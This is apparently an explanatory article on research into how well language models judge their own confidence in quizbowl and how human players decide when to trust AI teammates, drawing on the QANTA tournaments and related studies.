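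*Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text* (Sung, 2025), a Maryland dissertation co-directed by Boyd-Graber, adds a version closer to the game, in which a player can buzz only once. This version treats the model's confidence at each clue as its chance of buzzing there if it has not already buzzed. In the example above, the model would buzz on the first clue with probability 0.9 and on the second with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. It does not have the right answer until the third clue, where it would buzz with probability 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.024, so its correct answer would almost never count.

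Two older measures help show what the models did wrong. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the 50% model above scores zero. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It depends partly on accuracy, but a model gets its best average score by reporting its real estimate. Expected calibration error gives evidence of poor calibration that does not depend on CalScore. On the GRACE questions, it was 0.224 for GPT-4o and 0.259 for GPT-4, so their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average.

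### Were people better at knowing when they were right?

To separate confidence from knowledge, the group had 15 players answer 35 to 40 questions each outside the matches. After every clue, the players wrote down their best guess and whether they would buzz. When their guess was right, people were more than 50% likely to buzz on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. When the guess was wrong, people were usually less likely to buzz than the models. As more clues were given, people also became more likely to buzz on a right answer, while models became less likely to.

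The 45% figure depends partly on how confident the researchers required the models to be before buzzing. A GPT model buzzed only if it gave the words of its answer a combined probability above about 97%, a threshold the group had set using ordinary questions. With a lower threshold, the models would have buzzed on more of their right answers, but also on more of their wrong ones, where they were already doing worse than people. The threshold therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

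The players noticed the problem during the matches. One said the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it. On a question about Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". They did best when a clue contained a telling name, such as the protein TRF2 in a question on telomeres, and did badly when a clue described a piece of music by Ravel without its title. The neural networks of 2018 had relied on names in much the same way.

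In every subject, however, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human players, while GPT-4 had a worse one. According to the site results in QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*, GPT-4o won 14 of its 18 games against people, GPT-4 won 9 of 18, and Mistral won 3 of 20. (These add up to 56 games, one more than the paper reports.) GPT-4o won most of its games despite its overconfidence, but winning takes knowledge as well as judgment, so its record does not prove that it was well calibrated.

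The way the questions were written also put the models at a disadvantage. Writers had looked for clues that made GPT-3.5 give wrong answers with high confidence, but nobody had selected clues to make people overconfident. Later models from the same company probably share some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses. The offline test also had only 15 players. The study is therefore good evidence that these models were poorly calibrated on hard tossups, but weaker evidence that people are better calibrated in general.

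### How well calibrated are the models of 2026?

Overconfidence is still common in quizbowl systems. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) report in *AI, Take the Wheel* that in the 2025 tournaments, where people and AI systems played on the same teams, 29.4% of AI buzzes were wrong, compared with 20.0% of human buzzes. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the system that led the 2026 QANTA competition on tossups. It buzzed only when its stated confidence was at least 90%, but only 72.5% of its buzzes were correct. The system ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and rather old model, so this result is a poor guide to the best models.

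Stronger models can score about as well as a person. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some required exact arithmetic, and others were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer's 0.105. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.053. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence every time. One volunteer is a weak basis for comparing models with people, but the differences between models were large, and the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not have the lowest calibration error among the models.

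Newer models differ just as much. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six companies, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5's confidence nearly matched its accuracy on the plain questions and was mildly too high when the evidence was buried.

The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be far wider on problems at the edge of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on the 87 that the researchers kept, but solved nine (10.3%). Picking problems this way favors those whose difficulty the model has underestimated, so the gap might be smaller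 if someone else chose the problems.

Its confidence was still useful for choosing between problems. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. A solved problem had a higher rating than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A mathematician could reasonably have used the ratings to decide what to try first, but would have been badly wrong to expect three-quarters of the top-rated problems to be solved.

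## When do people trust an AI teammate, and when should they?

An AI teammate is useful if it knows things that people don't and people can tell when to listen to it. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) studied what each side knows by comparing the answers of 155 quizbowl players and about 70 AI systems on old tossups. They counted a tossup as a new question each time it gained a clue, which gave 3,042 questions.

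The item response model behind AdvScore gives each player a single skill, so a player who has the edge on one question has it on all of them. The method in this study, CAIMIRA, gives each player and each system five skills. The chance of a right answer is

*p* = σ(*r*₁(*s*₁ − *d*₁) + … + *r*₅(*s*₅ − *d*₅)),

where *s*₁ to *s*₅ are the skills, *d*₁ to *d*₅ are the question's difficulties, and σ is the same curve as in CalScore. The weights *r*₁ to *r*₅ add up to 1 and show how much the question depends on each skill. Suppose a question depends 80% on one skill and 20% on another. A person who is one point above the difficulty on the first and one point below on the second has a chance of σ(0.8 − 0.2), or 65%. A system with the opposite strengths has a 35% chance.

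The program found the five skills itself, and the researchers then named them by looking at the questions that needed each one. People were strongest on questions that describe characters or events, often from fiction, without naming them. Large language models such as GPT-4 Turbo were strongest on historical questions with a clear gap to fill, such as who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular French castle (Richard the Lionheart). Both people and models did well on science.

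Humans led partly because the comparison was between groups of people and single AI systems. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers also grouped up to 15 players and used their majority answer. GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players even on the indirect questions. However, the tossups had been public since 2011, so the models may have memorized some of them.

### The 2025 tournaments

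In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor and colleagues put people and AI systems on the same teams and recorded when the people relied on the AI. They ran two tournaments in June 2025, one in person and one online. Over 24 games, 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents built by entrants in a four-week open competition. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some combined several models to answer, check the answer and set a confidence level. The agents' accuracy on the study's questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

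Teams took turns drafting two agents each, with the lowest-scoring team choosing first. They knew the agents only by nicknames such as RodeRunner and Magicarp and had to judge them by their play. They did this fairly well. In the in-person tournament, the correlation between an agent's popularity in the draft and the points it earned was 0.76. Online it was 0.57, which was not statistically significant with only eight agents.

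### When to mute an agent

On tossups the agents buzzed and answered on their own, so a team had to decide in advance whether to let them. Between questions, the team could mute an agent, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. One tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat. An agent buzzed and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

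Gor and colleagues estimated how many tossup points each team would have earned if it had never muted its agents. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting. Teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every agent would do on every question. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too readily and missed out on its agents' right answers.

Teams muted an agent at the best moment only 9% of the time, while 73% of mutes came late and 18% came early. Late muting is hard to avoid because a team usually has to see an agent fail before having a reason to mute it. Early mutes came 9.8 questions too soon on average, so these teams lost a useful agent for about half a game.

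These estimates leave out the bonuses. A correct buzz also wins a bonus, worth about 24 points at the teams' final accuracy, and a wrong buzz gives the opponents an uncontested chance at both the question and the bonus. Counting bonuses could change which mutings were worthwhile.

### One bonus, step by step

On bonuses, people saw the agents' answers before deciding, and even muted agents contributed. One part of a bonus asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players conferred and answered nitrogen. This first answer recorded what they would have said alone, so it earned no points, and nobody told them whether it was right.

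The screen then showed an answer, a confidence and an explanation from each agent. RodeRunner set up the problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. (Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen.) Magicarp answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The players kept nitrogen and earned 10 points, which they would have lost by following the more confident agent.

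Over all the bonus parts, the final answers were much better than the players' first answers:

| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| The players' first answer | 42.6% |
| One of their two agents, picked at random | 59.2% |
| The better of the two agents' answers every time | 77.5% |
| The team's final answer | 81.4% |

The players or at least one agent had the right answer 80.5% of the time. The teams were right slightly more often than that, so they did better than if they had always picked the best answer already proposed. When all of the proposed answers were wrong, the team still found the right one in the discussion that followed 5.5% of the time.

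The comparison with a random agent makes the partnership look somewhat better than it was. The best agents got about 80% of the study's questions right, so a team that always copied one of them might have done nearly as well. But the players did not know at the start which agents were best.

Much of the gain came from players deferring to the AI. In about half of the cases, the players had no first answer or were not confident in the one they had. They then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. The paper's title comes from one team that liked to say "AI, take the wheel" when it deferred, after the Carrie Underwood song "Jesus, Take the Wheel".

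### How often did people misjudge the advice?

Under-reliance means failing to adopt an AI's correct answer when one's own is wrong. To measure it, Gor and colleagues took the cases where a team's first answer was wrong and the right one appeared somewhere in an agent's output. Teams kept their first answer in 3.7% of those cases. Over-reliance means giving up one's own correct answer for an AI's wrong one. To measure that, they took the cases where a team's first answer was right and at least one agent was wrong. Teams switched answers in 1.5% of those cases.

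Both rates are probably too low by these definitions. The over-reliance figure covers every case in which a team began right, including those where both agents were also right and could not have misled anyone. In a preprint with slightly different totals, Gor and colleagues give a rate of 4.5% (11 out of 245) for cases where the two agents disagreed. For under-reliance, the counts in an appendix chart of the published paper imply a rate of about 7% (36 out of 514). The under-reliance rate is still higher, but the comparison is based on a few dozen mistakes.

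Most of those mistakes came from confident teams. According to the preprint, teams that were confident in a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct one 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. The strongest teams tended to rely on AI too little and the weakest too much.

Under-reliance rose to 60.7% when one agent agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one. The preprint's figure is 64.5%, based on only 31 cases. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it may have been a sensible way to play, since players could not know beforehand when the shared answer was wrong. In the appendix chart, the players and the agent that agreed with them were right in 184 cases where the other agent disagreed. They were wrong and the other agent was right in only 25. Sticking with the shared answer would therefore have worked 88% of the time, excluding cases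 where nobody was right.

### What did people go by?

One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams chose the answers they did when they revised their own:

| Reason for the choice | Share of choices | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| The two agents agreed | 54.8% | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| An agent's explanation | 4.4% | 85.7% |
| An agent's stated confidence | 2.2% | 52.3% |
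| An agent's reputation | 2.0% | 69.2% |
| No clear reason | 1.5% | 31.2% |

The perfect score for agreement does not show that two agreeing agents are always right. According to the preprint, the group counted only cases where the players or at least one agent had a right answer, which excluded cases where both agents agreed on a wrong answer and the players had also started with a wrong one. Agents that run on the same models may well share the same mistakes.

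Teams rarely relied on an agent's stated confidence, and when they did, they were right little more than half the time. The preprint's percentages work out to six right answers in 11 cases, which is very little evidence. A better reason for caution is that different people built the agents, so one agent's 90% might not mean the same as another's. Teams relied on an agent's reputation just as rarely (one player advised, "trust System 1, not System 7, bro"), but those choices were right somewhat more often.

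Teams also seemed to get better at choosing between agents that disagreed. They picked the right answer 27.1% of the time at first and 87.5% by the end. Each round had its own theme, such as music or spatial reasoning, so some of this improvement may be due to the topics.

### Which explanations did people trust?

Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation, such as its length and whether it contained quotation marks. They tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which of two explanations people would choose.

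The best predictor of a right answer was GPT-4o's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question, which was 76% accurate. A rating for coherent reasoning was 72% accurate. People's choices followed more superficial features. Quotation marks predicted their choices with 70% accuracy and similarity to the question's wording with about 63%, though both were weak signs of a right answer. Citing specific clues as evidence was the only feature that ranked high for predicting both right answers and people's choices.

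In one case, Magicarp agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while another agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred how the second agent cited the question, and switched to its answer, which was right.

The results on trust are weaker than those on correctness because they come from 90 human choices rather than 3,720 AI answers. With 57 features, about three would pass the usual significance test by chance. GPT-4o may also have rated some explanations highly because it recognized the right answer, which doesn't help a player who doesn't know it.

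An earlier experiment also found that quotations could make a wrong explanation convincing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues, including Boyd-Graber, asked 80 crowdworkers in five groups of 16 to judge whether claims from the FM2 dataset were true. People without help were right 59% of the time. Those who read ten Wikipedia passages reached 73%, and those who read an explanation by ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) reached 74% in less than half the time.

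People who had ChatGPT's help were right 87% of the time when it was right, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong. People without help were right on 49% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. ChatGPT was right on 78% of all the claims, so the people it helped would have done slightly better by always copying its answer.

Si and colleagues also tried showing people one explanation for why the claim was true and another for why it was false. People's accuracy rose to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had originally got wrong, but fell to 73% on those it had got right. They had become less likely to accept an explanation, whether it was right or wrong.

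The quizbowl players were much harder to mislead than the crowdworkers. They knew more about the subjects, had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and could compare two agents. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

### Has AI earned the trust it gets?

Boyd-Graber told Carroll that "AI is banking on trust that it hasn't earned", and that people have too little faith in their own judgment. He thinks the worst case is when people have the right answer and give it up because of the computer.

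His criticism of AI fits the 2025 results, since the agents buzzed wrongly more often than people and their stated confidence was unreliable. His claim about people fits the bonus results much less well. Teams kept 98% of their right answers, and when they relied too little on the AI, it was mostly because they trusted themselves too much. Teams did often leave a poor agent active too long before muting it, which gives his claim some support, though they could hardly have known this in advance. The crowdworkers' results support him more clearly.

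The bonus results may miss some of the cases that worry him. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a question whose answer was Luxembourg City. Teams had discussed Luxembourg, but the agents' suggestions of Bonn and Brussels drew them away from it. If a team's first official answer is wrong, the study treats the team as wrong from the start, even if one player had the right answer, so it cannot count the case as over-reliance. Still, the study gives no reason to think that quizbowl players in general trust AI too much.

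The results are also hard to extend to other people and systems. The researchers did not vary the confidence scores or explanations at random, so a good explanation may simply have come with an easier question. The players were experts, and the prize winners included one of the paper's authors and two of its question writers. Writers had aimed the questions at known AI weaknesses, which probably made AI mistakes more common than in ordinary use. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025. If newer models are right more often, people who overrule them as often as these players did will reject more right answers.

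### Better teammates, and a price on advice

Gor and colleagues make five recommendations to designers. People should be able to turn AI help on or off by topic, and confidence scores should mean the same thing across systems. The interface should keep a running record of where the AI has been right and wrong, and point out subjects where the AI is strong and the user is weak. Explanations should cite specific evidence. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations did this, but the group has not tested any of the five changes in an experiment.

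The next tournament gave players more control. TRAILS, a Maryland-based institute for trustworthy AI that co-sponsored the event, announced in *QANTA 2026* that it would take place on June 27 and 28, 2026, with photographs, maps and diagrams among the clues. On tossups, people see each image while the moderator reads the accompanying text, and computers receive the image once the moderator finishes that text, according to QANTA's *Rules Overview*. The organizers do not appear to have published results from the human matches.

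Under QANTA's *Human Rules*, teams can let a computer buzz freely, mute it, or watch its confidence and buzz on its behalf. On bonuses, the 2026 rules award 10 points for a right answer if the team has not looked at the AI's answers and 5 if it has. A team that looks and then declines to answer gets 1 point if nobody had the right answer.

At the average accuracy of 2025, the two choices would be almost equally good. Answering alone would earn 10 × 0.426, or about 4.3 points per part, and looking would earn 5 × 0.814, or about 4.1, plus a little from declining to answer. Looking can never earn more than 5 points, so a team that is more than 50% sure of its own answer should not look. Players therefore have to judge their own knowledge before they see any advice. Because confident teams have little reason to look, researchers will learn less about how those teams react to an AI that disagrees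 with them.
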